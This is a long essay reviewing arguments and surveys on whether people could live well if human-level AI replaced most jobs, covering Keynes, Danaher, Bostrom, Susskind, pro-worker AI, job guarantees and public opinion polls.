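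Narayanan thinks today's jobs will become "radically different" and that people and AI working together could reach what he calls "co-superintelligence". He advises people to build skills that complement AI, along with agency, taste and judgement. He thinks those who expect AI to replace them may rush to get rich before their skills lose value, and could miss the best time in history to learn. But taste may be risky to rely on, because buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment rated the AI's games as more creative than the professionals'.

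He is probably right that the change will take time. On Patel's podcast, Imas gave the example of American telephone operators. The technology to replace them existed in 1920, but companies took about 20 years to do it. Most of the operators found other work, at lower pay, so slow change can still leave people worse off.

Narayanan's argument, though, is about the transition to human-level AI, while Russell is asking about the world after it. The argument also applies only "unless and until" there is some break with past patterns, such as one caused by self-improving AI. If machines could also do the deciding and testing, people might become the bottleneck. Patel and Trammell think firms could organise production around AIs that work thousands of times faster than people, in which case a human anywhere in the process would slow it down or spoil the result.

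### How the view does on the five tests

The main strength of a world where people work for one another is that it gives them purpose. When a pupil wants a human teacher, that teacher has work that no machine could do instead, which a job guarantee can't ensure. Such a world can also work economically if people keep preferring human workers and enough of the income from machines reaches ordinary customers.

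Having people work for one another does much worse at securing everyone a living. Some people are shy, ill or hard to like, and some live far from anyone with money, so a decent version of this future would need to give them another source of income. Keeping human judges and lawmakers would help people stay in control, but those officials would have little real power if a few owners paid almost everyone's wages.

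This future looks easier to reach than most imagined ones because the jobs already exist. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans working in care, education, hospitality and similar services. Many of them are badly paid, and their working lives would have to improve first.

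## The view that people can live well without jobs

The workshop participants who favoured a basic income thought that most people could live well without a job. Keynes made the best-known case for this almost a century ago, although the prospect frightened him. Later writers have tried to describe in more detail what people would do all day.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) early in the Great Depression, when many people in Britain thought economic progress was over. He thought they were mistaking growing pains for old age. He noted that capital growing at 2% a year multiplies more than sevenfold in a century, and that technical efficiency was also rising by more than 1% a year. He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. Barring major wars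 and a large rise in population, he thought people would by then have solved the economic problem, the struggle for subsistence.

Keynes divided needs into two kinds, absolute and relative. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbours have, and a high enough income satisfies them. They feel relative needs only because they want to be above other people, and no income satisfies those, since the neighbours get richer too. He expected that once people had met their absolute needs, they would want to work less and spend their energy on other things.

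Humanity would then face its "permanent problem", which was how to use its freedom to live "wisely and agreeably and well". Keynes doubted that people were ready. He thought evolution had fitted them to struggle for a living, and he feared a general "nervous breakdown" when the struggle ended. He believed such breakdowns were already common among the wives of rich men, who no longer had to cook, clean and mend but could find nothing they enjoyed more. The rich in general, he wrote, had "failed disastrously" at leisure. These were his impressions of his own class. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reviews much better evidence on people without jobs, including financially dependent spouses.

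Keynes's essay presents the fifteen-hour week more as a treatment for the nervous breakdown he feared than as a forecast of how little work the economy would need, though people often quote it as a forecast. He thought that for a long time most people would need some work to be contented, so society should share out whatever was left as widely as possible, and three hours a day would be enough. Under full automation, no necessary work would be left to share, and the three hours would start to look like a job guarantee.

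He also hoped that people would stop admiring the pursuit of money and become less "purposive". He described a purposive man who does not love his cat but only his cat's kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens, and so on for ever. Such a man cares about the distant results of his activities and never enjoys the activities themselves. This challenges anyone who thinks a good life has to make a difference to something. Keynes would say that part of what people fear losing is a bad habit that is useful only while everyone is poor.

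With just over three years to go, income per person in Britain and the United States is already within the range Keynes forecast, despite a world war and a fourfold rise in the world's population. But people still work far more than fifteen hours a week. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom guessed that people work about 25% less than they did in 1930. A typical week then was around 48 hours, so reaching fifteen required a cut of more than two-thirds.

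Part of the explanation is that people took their leisure in other forms. Bostrom mentions longer education, holidays, parental leave and retirement, none of which shortens the ordinary working week. But people used most of the gains to consume more, and he thinks much of that consumption was an attempt to outdo one another. If two billionaires each want the biggest yacht in the world, no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. Keynes knew about such wants but seems to have underestimated them.

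Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* gives a different reason, which is that the well-off have taken most of the gains from higher productivity since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. A cleaner whose pay has hardly risen can't afford to halve her hours, however rich her country has become.

This does not mean that people will always find work. Wanting bigger yachts explains why people keep working when somebody will pay them to. Bostrom points out that under full automation they might want more money just as much and still find no employer. Unequal gains are a more worrying precedent, because machines could produce plenty without most people benefiting.

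### Danaher's world of games

The legal philosopher John Danaher wants to hasten the end of work, a prospect Keynes dreaded. He defends four propositions in his 2019 book, *Automation and Utopia*, and lists them in *Automation and Utopia is now available*. The first is that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always appreciate.

By work he means anything people do for pay, or in the hope of later pay, as with an unpaid internship, so digging someone else's garden for money counts but digging your own does not. In FUTURES Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, he accepted that many people like their jobs, but he calls work "structurally bad" because of the terms on which people have to do it. As Dublin Review of Books' *What are we going to do?* (2019) explains, he grants that jobs can offer skill, community, status and a chance to contribute. But he thinks weaker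 unions, electronic surveillance and growing inequality are taking these away.

The reviewer, John Fanning, felt that Danaher relied too heavily on a Gallup poll in which only 15% of workers were "engaged" by their work, since a single answer can't capture how people feel about something so complicated. More basically, a union or a law could fix much of what Danaher complains about, so his evidence supports improving jobs at least as well as it supports eliminating them. Reeves and Sinnicks (2022) object that some kinds of work are too essential to human life to do away with. Danaher's definition partly answers this, because people could still raise children and nurse their parents without being paid.

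He is much less enthusiastic about automating the rest of life. Like Russell, he uses *WALL-E* as a warning. People get much of the meaning in their lives from making a difference to the world, and a machine that acts for them cuts the connection between what they do and what happens.

One response would be for people to merge with machines to keep up with them. Danaher admires the colour-blind artist Neil Harbisson, who has an antenna in his skull that lets him hear colours, and he likes the idea of people exploring new senses and eventually space. But he thinks implants designed to keep workers employable would "double down on the worst features" of the economy. People would have to compete on implants as they now compete on degrees, and he suspects the first cyborg workers would be warehouse staff in powered suits. He also thinks the technology is a long way off.

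So Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people build their lives around games. He borrows a definition from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who held that every game has a goal, rules that forbid the easiest way of reaching it, and players who accept those rules for the sake of playing. In golf, the goal is to get a ball into a hole, and the rules make players hit it with a club instead of carrying it there and dropping it in. On this definition, chess on a wooden board is as virtual as any computer game. Danaher thinks such a life could be a good one because players can master difficult skills, treat each other well or badly, and need never run out of new games. They would still have families, friends and neighbours to help.

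People would not all want the same games, so Danaher adds an idea from Robert Nozick. Since no single society could suit everyone, Nozick proposed a framework in which people form whatever communities they like and move between them, while a minimal state keeps the peace. But land is limited, and some communities would want to convert or conquer the others. Danaher suggests putting many of the communities in computer simulations, where there is room for all of them.

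He objects to automation because it cuts people off from making a difference to the world, but the games he proposes don't reconnect them. He admits that retreating into virtual worlds can look "tantamount to giving up", but argues that the skill is real even when a game's goal is arbitrary. He and the philosopher Sven Nyholm have since examined how far automation threatens achievement.

I would be easier to accept the retreat if players controlled the worlds they retreated to.

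Danaher himself warns that automating technologies distract and manipulate people. Virtual worlds would run on similar technology, and somebody would own it. A player whose friends and reputation are all in one company's world can't easily leave when the company changes the rules.

### Bostrom's five defences

Danaher's players have lost their jobs, but they still have to exercise and study. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" world, where nobody needs to make an effort for any practical purpose.

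In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom argues in stages, starting with a world without jobs. He calls this problem "shallow redundancy" and regards it as the easier one. His answer is a leisure culture that would educate people to enjoy the arts, sport, nature, food, conversation and spiritual life. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, found this answer persuasive.

"Deep redundancy" begins when machines can also do the things people do for themselves. Nobody needs to go for a run if tiny robots can condition their muscles overnight, or to study if a machine can edit the knowledge into their brain. As Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* explains, if an AI nanny were better at every part of bringing up a child, parents who did it themselves would always be doing the child some harm. Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together, and wonders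 what shape a life would have without those needs. In the last stage, people can also redesign their own bodies, minds and desires.

Human-level AI would bring only the first stage, at least at first. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom said that loading a skill into a brain would mean reading and rewriting a vast number of its connections, which seems to require mature superintelligence. Until then, people will have to read a book to understand it. People in the world Russell asks about would therefore still have to practise the piano, and they could use Bostrom's answers even if they didn't believe that the robots he describes would exist.

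The Independent reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility. The simplest is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives a more attractive example, walking through the woods at sunrise with the joy you felt when your first child was born.

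Bostrom then adds rich experience, so that people take pleasure in something worth their attention, such as beauty or a deep truth. Someone with a better mind might appreciate quantum physics in a way that few people can now. He notes that in some traditional ideas of heaven, the blessed likewise spend eternity contemplating God.

A person who only contemplates is still rather passive, so the next defence is that people can live well by doing things they value for their own sake. Alexander's example is an English aristocrat who walks his dog, plays snooker and reads Jane Austen by the fire. He is probably quite happy, even though nothing depends on whether he finishes the novel.

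People who want a purpose can adopt one. Climbers on Everest already do this. A helicopter could take them up, but they have decided that only climbing counts. People could still adopt such goals if machines were much better, because the climbers' goal is to reach the top without a machine's help.

The last defence of this view is that people can find purposes in culture and relationships. If a friend you care about wants you to do something yourself, a machine can't do it for you. On Clearer Thinking, the host, Spencer Greenberg, gave the example of a wedding speech. The couple might be disappointed if you let an AI write it, even if the speech was excellent. Traditions can work the same way, since a family that sent robots to perform its rituals would not be keeping up its traditions.

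Bostrom expects people to notice more of these reasons once the urgent ones have gone. He compares the less urgent reasons to stars, which are there all day but can't be seen until the sun goes down.

This last defence seems to me the strongest

This gives people something to do that matters to someone else. It also resembles the market for human services, without the wages. In Bi's interview, Bostrom applied it to parents. Replacing a parent with a robot double might improve the parenting without the child noticing, but it would end the child's relationship with that particular parent. He thinks people can reasonably value that relationship for its own sake.

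Alexander is less convinced. In one version of Bostrom's idea, a person arranges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, which gives the friend a real reason to climb it. Alexander finds this gimmicky, though he thinks a player whose whole community cares about the World Cup has a natural version of it. He also doubts that sport would survive. If scientists could use weightlifters' genes and training plans to predict exactly how much they would lift, a contest would reveal very little. This objection assumes complete knowledge of human biology, which human-level AI would not provide straight away.

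Alexander's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that none of the short stories in Bostrom's book takes place in the utopia. He thinks a story would be a fair test of the idea, and after finishing the book he was not sure he could write one. He could imagine sports, communities and rituals, but not how a whole world without limits would fit together. He most liked a brief suggestion of zones where the machines would not rescue people, but he noted that a climber dying in a crevasse there might change her mind and call for help.

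According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and people whose efforts are redundant could not do that. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good. He also argues that pleasure and beauty might make up for some loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't say how much pleasure makes up for how much meaning, so nobody can tell whether the exchange is worth it. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) suggests a shorter reply, which is that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. Bostrom mentions this only in passing.

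In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson calls it quite unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, at peace and in control of such a world for long. He adds that Bostrom writes for people with the values of Western academics and has little to say to anyone who cares about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. Bostrom might accept much of this. He told Clearer Thinking that he was not trying to sell a utopia, and he deliberately set aside the problems of making AI safe and governing it.

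### Susskind on the state and free time

Daniel Susskind, who led the 2021 project with Russell, thinks governments will have to be involved in creating a leisure culture. In his 2020 book, *A World Without Work*, he called for leisure policies alongside the policies governments already have for jobs.

Susskind's *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023) separates the problem of replacing lost income from the problem of replacing lost meaning. He thinks economists exaggerate how closely meaning depends on work. In a survey of 17 rich countries, only a quarter of people mentioned their job when asked what gave their life meaning. Attitudes to work have also varied widely. Ancient Thebes barred people from office unless they had kept out of trade for ten years, so a Theban might have found it odd to look to a job for dignity.

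Liberal philosophers usually want the state to stay neutral about what makes a life good. Susskind argues that this becomes impossible when there are too few jobs. A government that creates jobs favours work, and one that doesn't favours family, community and leisure. A choice between a job guarantee and a basic income is partly a choice between these ways of living.

Governments already influence how people live. Britain encourages children to swim and ride bicycles, and makes many museums free. Pension systems push leisure towards the end of life. Susskind argues that until recently such effects were mostly accidental, since officials designed pensions to give old people an income, not because they thought old age was the best time for leisure. If there were far less work, governments would have to justify such policies by saying what a good life is.

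Susskind is persuasive that governments can't avoid the issue, but he doesn't show that they would handle it well. Someone who depends on the state for an income might not want it to influence how she spends her free time as well. A lot depends on the method. A town that opens a swimming pool gives people another option, but it would take away their freedom if it cut the payments of anyone who didn't swim. Susskind's paper doesn't set out a programme that would show which methods he would accept.

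*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) suggests that replacing jobs is an improvement only if other institutions supply everything people got from jobs at least as well. A government that gave everyone an income but closed the public libraries would not meet this standard, because jobs provide more than income.

### What the heads of AI companies describe

*What if Everything Goes Right?* (Burke, 2026) collects some predictions from the people building AI. Elon Musk has spoken of a future where "no job is needed", and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, of a "renaissance of creativity and discovery". These are mainly claims about abundance, with very little about how people would spend their days.

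Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written at greater length in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay is detailed about medicine, where he thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five or ten, and about growth in poor countries, but it has much less on work and meaning. Amodei argues that a task isn't meaningless just because an AI could do it better, since most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. His examples are getting better at a video game and cycling up a mountain faster. He is unsure how the economy would work and suspects that a basic income would be only a small part of the answer.

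Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is mostly about dangers. He wrote there that it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. He deliberately repeated most of his earlier answer, and added that society would have to stop tying people's self-worth to the economic value they produce.

Altman wrote in 2025 that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Musk has compared future jobs to growing vegetables in the back garden, which some people enjoy even though they could buy them in a shop. Demis Hassabis has said that people may need "a new philosophy of how to live". Burke reports that Hassabis points to sport, meditation and the arts as things people enjoy even though they aren't useful.

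Most people who enjoy these activities have jobs or once had them, so a bike ride is a break from work. Amodei's argument also doesn't address part of the worry. A plumber who isn't the best in the world still knows that a family with a burst pipe needs somebody to come. Under full automation, the family wouldn't need a human plumber.

Burke similarly objects that leisure does not solve the problem of being redundant. He cites the psychologists Morris Rosenberg and Claire McCullough, who found that people feel they matter when others depend on them, pay attention to them and regard them as important. He fears that great mathematicians would become entertainers and that human intelligence would be "a parlor trick". Mathematicians may feel that way, but a grandfather who teaches his granddaughter to fish has all three things Rosenberg and McCullough describe, even though the economy does not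 need either of them to catch fish.

So the company leaders could answer Burke by discussing the people who would depend on one another, but they have mostly listed hobbies. Bostrom has discussed such people more than any of them have.

### A life of leisure and the five tests

A world of leisure has a simpler economy than one in which people earn their living from one another, because machines make what people need and nobody has to find customers. The visions of such a world are weaker on things that stay scarce, such as houses on the bay, and leave open who would get them.

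None of these writers shows how everyone would be sure of a living. According to the Dublin Review of Books, Danaher leaves it to "redistributive changes in the welfare system", and Bostrom assumes the problem has gone away. A description of good hobbies can't settle the large question of who would pay for a basic income and whether they would keep paying.

Defenders of this view have a better answer about purpose than their critics allow. A choir short of altos needs the one who turns up, even if a machine could sing her part. The hospice volunteers Russell admires are needed in the same way. These people have somebody who would miss them, and a solitary player of computer games may not. A parent choosing a world for a child would probably care more about whether she would find people who would miss her than about how many games it had. Without a workplace, those who are shy or new in town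 might find it hard to meet such people.

The view is weakest on how people without jobs would keep control over those they depend on. Workers who dislike how their country is run can go on strike, but people who live entirely on what machines produce have no work to withdraw. Danaher's players would depend on whoever ran their worlds, and Susskind's citizens would depend on a government that paid them and helped to shape their free time. Both groups would need votes that counted, or a share in the machines that nobody could take away.

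The move away from jobs could be gradual. Keynes expected larger and larger groups of people to escape economic necessity, and retirement already allows this to some extent. Countries could shorten the working week a day at a time and see how people used the extra day off. But hours have hardly fallen since the 1980s, even as productivity has risen, so somebody would have to decide to shorten them.

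## The view that machines should not replace human work

Imas, Keynes and Danaher disagree about what people will do, but all expect machines to take over most of today's work. Many people reject that premise. Engineers and employers choose which machines to build and buy, so a society could decide to keep people in work and develop its machines to support that goal.

### Tools that make workers more valuable

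Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, imagine an airline choosing between two software products for its mechanics, either of which might keep the planes flying. One makes a mechanic's training worthless by guiding "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, and its developers hope eventually to use a robot instead. The other makes that training more valuable by suggesting tests to a trained technician, filling in the paperwork and setting practice problems, much as a flight simulator does for pilots.

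The three economists call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They think only technology that creates new tasks is certain to be pro-worker, as the car was when it created a need for mechanics, but simpler tools can be too. In 2024 a Chinese delivery platform gave couriers with impaired hearing a chatbot that turned their typed messages into speech and customers' speech into text. These couriers' customer reviews had been worse than other couriers', but with the chatbot they caught up and then did better, because they had more experience.

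Acemoglu and colleagues think poor incentives discourage firms from buying such tools, even if the tools would be good for business. Workers who are hard to replace can demand a share of a firm's profits, so managers may automate their jobs to reduce their bargaining power, even if total output falls. AI companies have also built their businesses around selling automation, and many people in the field regard AGI as its highest goal.

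The economist Joshua Gans shares Acemoglu and colleagues' wish for a more equal economy but not their definition of pro-worker AI. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he points out that expertise commands a high price partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a skill widely can make it cheaper. Universal education took away the advantage of people who could already read and write, yet nobody calls it anti-worker. Gans also doubts that anyone can predict which tools will help workers. Acemoglu and colleagues partly concede this. They praise an AI assistant that advises cleaners on stains and work orders, but admit that employers might make more money by using it to monitor the cleaners.

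The larger problem is that their case for collaboration depends on AI being unreliable. They argue that a machine that works alone has to be almost flawless, whereas a stethoscope helps a doctor without being infallible. Human-level AI would be reliable enough to work alone on any job that a person can do reliably alone, and it could do the new tasks as well. In February 2026 they doubted that such AI was near, but the year's progress has made that judgement harder to rely on. Their advice could improve the years before human-level AI arrives, but after that, keeping workers valuable would require deciding not to build or use some machines.

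The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in "The Turing Trap" (2022) that researchers had aimed too much at imitating people and too little at extending what people can do. He asked readers to imagine that the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, from herding sheep to making pots. They would have had plenty of leisure, but their lives would have been far poorer and less healthy than ours, because most progress since then came from doing new things.

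This argument is much weaker for human-level AI, which could invent the vaccine as well as herd the sheep. Brynjolfsson's other argument gets stronger. He argues that workers can bargain as long as production needs them, but once machines can replace them, wealth and power pass to whoever controls the machines, and everyone else loses the means to change the arrangement. This trap is a reason to keep human work even if people would be happier without it.

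### Work as something owed to people

Some people would want to keep work even if everyone's income were secure. According to *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, a BBC summary of Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures, the economists who call basic income an admission of failure also fear that it would end striving. Rousse, in *A post-work world would be a solipsistic nightmare*, argues that people come to understand the world by trying, failing and having to answer to others. Rousse thinks that without work they would become spectators of life. Covit, in *Work in the Age of AI*, worries that an economy that provides plenty but takes away citizens' purpose undermines democracy.

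Members of a volunteer lifeboat crew also try, fail and answer to others, so Rousse's argument supports demanding shared activity, paid or unpaid. Paid work has the practical advantage of bringing colleagues and obligations to people who would never have looked for them.

Catholic teaching gives a different reason. In the 1981 encyclical *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II held that work exists for the sake of people, and that its dignity comes mainly from the person doing it rather than from the kind of work. He warned that technology could become almost an enemy when it takes away people's jobs or all their satisfaction in them. Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. If John Paul II was right, a weaver's work loses none of its dignity when a machine weaves better cloth. But the same is true of unpaid weaving, and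 his principle doesn't explain how the weaver would find buyers for the cloth.

### Waiting

The simplest way to keep human work is not to build AI that could do all of it. Russell's wish for a 50-year pause partly reflects this view. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. It listed "human economic obsolescence" among the reasons, alongside loss of control and extinction. The ban would last until the public strongly supported the technology and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Requiring public support means that people could reject even a safe superintelligence because they did not like the life it would bring.

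Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, went further in his 2025 essay "Keep the Future Human". He wants to stop AI that combines autonomy, generality and high intelligence, because that combination lets a machine replace a person. Governments would cap the computing power developers could use, and companies would keep making powerful but more limited tools.

Waiting would cost money, and if Amodei is right about how much AI could speed up medicine, a long delay would also mean the deaths of people it could have cured. Aguirre expects specialised tools to bring many of the same benefits. If they could bring most of them, waiting would do fairly little harm. But if curing cancer takes a general-purpose AI scientist, a country that waited would be protecting its researchers' jobs by leaving patients without a cure, and few people would defend that.

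### Taxes, reserved roles and guaranteed jobs

A government that allowed human-level AI could still limit what employers did with it. The mildest measure is to stop favouring machines in the tax code. In 2020 Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at between 25.5% and 33.5%, but equipment and software at about 5% after the tax cuts of 2017. That gap can make a machine cheaper to use than a worker even when the machine does the job slightly worse. Acemoglu and colleagues include a fairer tax code among their nine proposals.

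Taxing labor and machines equally would not save many jobs under full automation. Suppose a person costs $30 an hour and a machine does the same work for $1. To make them cost the same, a government would have to tax the machine $29 an hour. Customers would then pay as much as if the machine did not exist, so they would lose the abundance that was supposed to justify automation. If the tax stopped every employer from using the machine, it would also raise no money. A lower tax could help pay for a basic income, but employers would go on replacing people.

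A law or contract can reserve a role for people. New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and kept its pump attendants for decades after most other states had allowed drivers to fill their own tanks. Hollywood writers won a version of this in 2023, when their union and the studios agreed that AI could not count as a writer. Reserving roles works best when people can easily see who is doing the job, since it would be hard to stop an accountant from secretly letting a machine do the accounts.

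A job guarantee makes the government the employer of last resort and places no restrictions on private employers. *What Do Unemployed Workers Want* (Lehner, 2026) lists several trials in Europe, including one in the Austrian town of Marienthal. The largest scheme has been India's, which from 2006 employed between 5 and 100 million people a year. These programmes supplement an economy in which most workers have other employers. Under full automation, a guarantee might have to employ almost everyone who wanted a job.

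### A job that exists to keep someone busy

The philosopher Jon Elster raised the main objection to jobs created to give people self-respect in a 1980s essay on whether there should be a right to work. He argued that people gain self-respect from a job because someone wants what they produce, so a job can't provide it if they know the government created the job for that purpose. Self-respect is a by-product of doing something for another reason, much as people fall asleep more easily when they are not trying to.

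Gans has since built an economic model that helps show how this would work with machines. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), he separates the satisfaction of seeing a patient get better from that of knowing she got better because of you. The second depends on what would have happened without you. Suppose a carer's visit is worth 10 to a patient, and a neighbour's visit, worth 4, is the alternative. The carer then contributes 6. If a machine could provide a visit worth 9, the carer contributes only 1. If the machine's visit would be worth 12, the patient is worse off by 2 because a human has the job. Paying the carer more does not change any of these figures.

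The evidence so far is consistent with this, but the effect is small. Gans cites a 2024 study of 20 European countries by Milena Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev. It found that the average growth in robots between 2005 and 2020, 389%, was associated with a 3.5% drop in how meaningful workers found their jobs. But those robots could do only a few tasks, and most of the workers still knew that their employer needed them.

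Supporters of a job guarantee usually reply that the work is real. Today there are lonely pensioners to visit and rivers to clean, and nobody does these things because nobody pays for them. This reply answers Elster as long as the work would otherwise go undone, but under full automation a machine could clean the river.

A better reply is that a job can keep its point if people have a good reason for reserving it, other than keeping the jobholder occupied. If a rule keeps machines off juries, a juror who fails to turn up leaves an empty seat, and the juror's contribution is again compared with another person's, not a machine's. The juror has no reason to feel useless unless the rule itself is pointless. Elster's own argument allows for this, because self-respect would again be a by-product.

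There are reasons to reserve some work for people besides preserving their jobs. In 2013 American aviation regulators encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because those who always relied on the autopilot were losing their skills. A society that shared Russell's fear of forgetting how its own civilisation works might keep some human doctors and engineers in practice for the same reason. It might also reserve judging and lawmaking for humans to keep people in control. The case for requiring pump attendants is weaker, because once the pumps are safe and drivers can use them, the rule does little except preserve the job.

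This reply probably can't justify keeping a job for everyone. A country needs only so many doctors to preserve medical skill, and patients would have to agree to let them practice on them, even though a machine might give better care. But the reply does show that a society could keep a substantial amount of paid work without asking anyone to pretend the work is needed.

### Countries that do not hold back

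A country that reserves work for people also has to compete with countries that don't. If it keeps humans in its car factories, cars imported from automated factories will be far cheaper, and it will have to block those imports or lose the jobs anyway. If it taxes automation, its companies may move abroad.

Foreign competition puts much less pressure on work that has to happen locally. A primary school in Lyon does not compete with one in Shenzhen. A country could automate its factories completely, reserve teaching, nursing and court work for humans, and still have cheap cars. The result would look much like Imas's economy of human services, except that the law would protect the jobs even if customers stopped preferring human workers. People would pay for this through higher taxes or fees, and might think it worth the money.

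Countries have also improved working conditions without waiting for everyone else. The first convention of the International Labour Organization, in 1919, limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 a week. Britain and the United States never ratified it, but hours fell in both countries anyway. A country with a short working week lost only some output each year, whereas one that kept machines out of its laboratories could fall decades behind in medicine and weapons if its rivals' research went many times faster. Research and defence are therefore the hardest work to reserve for people, and at least the leading AI powers would have to agree to delay AGI itself. Aguirre thinks they could check on one another because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make.

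### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that many people want to keep jobs. For *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,041 people in 64 countries to choose between two societies in which AI handles most tasks. In the "Guaranteed Jobs Society", people would have jobs with shorter hours and better conditions. In the "Guaranteed Income Society", work would no longer be central. The jobs society was chosen by 52% and the income society by 39%. The other 9% had no preference, according to Perrigo's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026). In the same survey, 40% thought their own job was likely to be automated within ten years, and only 21% thought it should be.

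People who chose jobs mostly talked about purpose, stability and the company of others. Some feared that without jobs, other people would turn to drink, drugs or crime. Those who chose income thought they could do meaningful things without having to work to survive. Even people who were short of money preferred jobs, though those among them who disliked their current job split about evenly. Respondents seem to have had better jobs in mind than the ones they have now. About two-thirds said their work made a meaningful contribution to the world, but only 26.6% said it met their own standard for a good job.

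The choice was not quite fair, because the jobs came with shorter hours and better conditions. The sample was also far from typical of the world. The Project recruited people online, and 67% were under 35.

American polls have found similar views. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a survey in which Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Respondents preferred a job guarantee to a basic income, though people who had voted for Biden and then Harris leaned towards basic income. Younger people and non-voters were the most likely to welcome the freedom to pursue their own interests, but fewer than 30% of them did.

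Other polls cover policies closer to today's. In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, found that 75% of more than 2,000 adults would require people without disabilities to work or look for work to receive welfare. The Washington Examiner's *Americans Still Believe in Work. The AI Crowd Hasn’t Gotten the Memo* (2026) takes this as a warning to supporters of unconditional payments. But people who support work requirements while there are jobs may not support them when there are none. CSAIP, which develops economic policies for AI, reports in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) that measures on jobs and training were more popular than those on taxes, income support or ownership. It cautions that a popular policy may still be too small for the disruption.

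People don't object to all automation, either. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports a survey of 11 countries in spring 2024. Respondents most wanted strict rules on AI at work when it destroyed jobs without making firms more profitable. They wanted such rules much less when it also created new jobs, which full automation would not do.

The question is less hypothetical for people who are out of work. Lehner analysed telephone interviews from the summer of 2021 with 1,215 unemployed people in Austria. The interviewers described a voluntary job in a local non-profit activity for anyone unemployed for over a year, and a guaranteed, unconditional income for everyone. They chose the monthly payment at random for each person. The lowest, €1,000, was about the average unemployment benefit.

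| Monthly payment | Support guaranteed jobs | Support guaranteed income | Would take a guaranteed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 73% | 53% | 34% |
| €1,500 | 88% | 63% | 69% |
| €2,000 | 91% | 71% | 84% |

On average, 84% supported guaranteed jobs and 62% supported guaranteed income. Here too the wording favoured jobs, because the guaranteed income would have replaced existing benefits, while the jobs would have been added to them. At the two higher payments, most people supported both policies, as did nearly half at the lowest, so the choice between them may matter more to researchers than to the unemployed. About a third would have worked for roughly what an unemployed person already receives, which suggests that they wanted more from a job than money. Most of the others would have worked only for higher pay.

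People favour income over work much more when the question is about their own job. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. Only 26% of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits, and 81% were satisfied with it. Yet most said they would leave if guaranteed their full salary. One in five would stay even if offered 120% of it, and this share was much the same among rich and poor. Workers who valued their job for its own sake wanted more money to leave, but even their median price was 80% of salary, so many of them would apparently take a pay cut to stop working in that job.

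Jacobs's results don't contradict the others. If a nurse leaves her job today, her friends still work, shops still need staff and she can probably go back if she gets bored. She might well want to leave and still dread a world in which nobody has a job. She may also trust herself with free time more than she trusts her neighbours.

Surveys cannot measure how people would feel after ten years in such a world. Respondents imagine it from a sentence or two and judge it by the standards of a society where being out of work is often shameful and usually means being poor. Their children might see it differently, though that would not settle whether the change was good. The answers do show the opposition a government would face if it tried to abolish jobs now, and what people would expect any replacement for jobs to provide.

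They may also show whom people trust. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 56% distrusted their government to do what is right. Asked what their community should get if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and only 10% chose cash. But asked how a global AI fund should deliver its help, 67% wanted cash sent straight to people. The Project suspects people want public services but don't trust public institutions to run them. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the survey, told Perrigo that people are more confident that they can get ahead through work than that an AI economy will give them a good, stable income. Some of those who chose guaranteed jobs may simply have wanted an income that nobody could easily take away.

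## Whether human labour would still earn a living

A wage is secure only while employers would rather pay a person than run a machine. Until now they have often had to hire people, because every machine has left some work that only people could do. Under full automation they could always use a machine instead, and the most they would pay a person would depend on what the machines cost.

### Why machines have not ended work so far

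A new machine usually takes over some of the tasks in a job and leaves the rest. Autor (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, gives the example of writing a research paper. Computers took over calculating, proofreading and distributing copies, while people still led the team, thought of hypotheses and wrote the text. Someone who is good at the remaining tasks gets more done and may be worth more to an employer.

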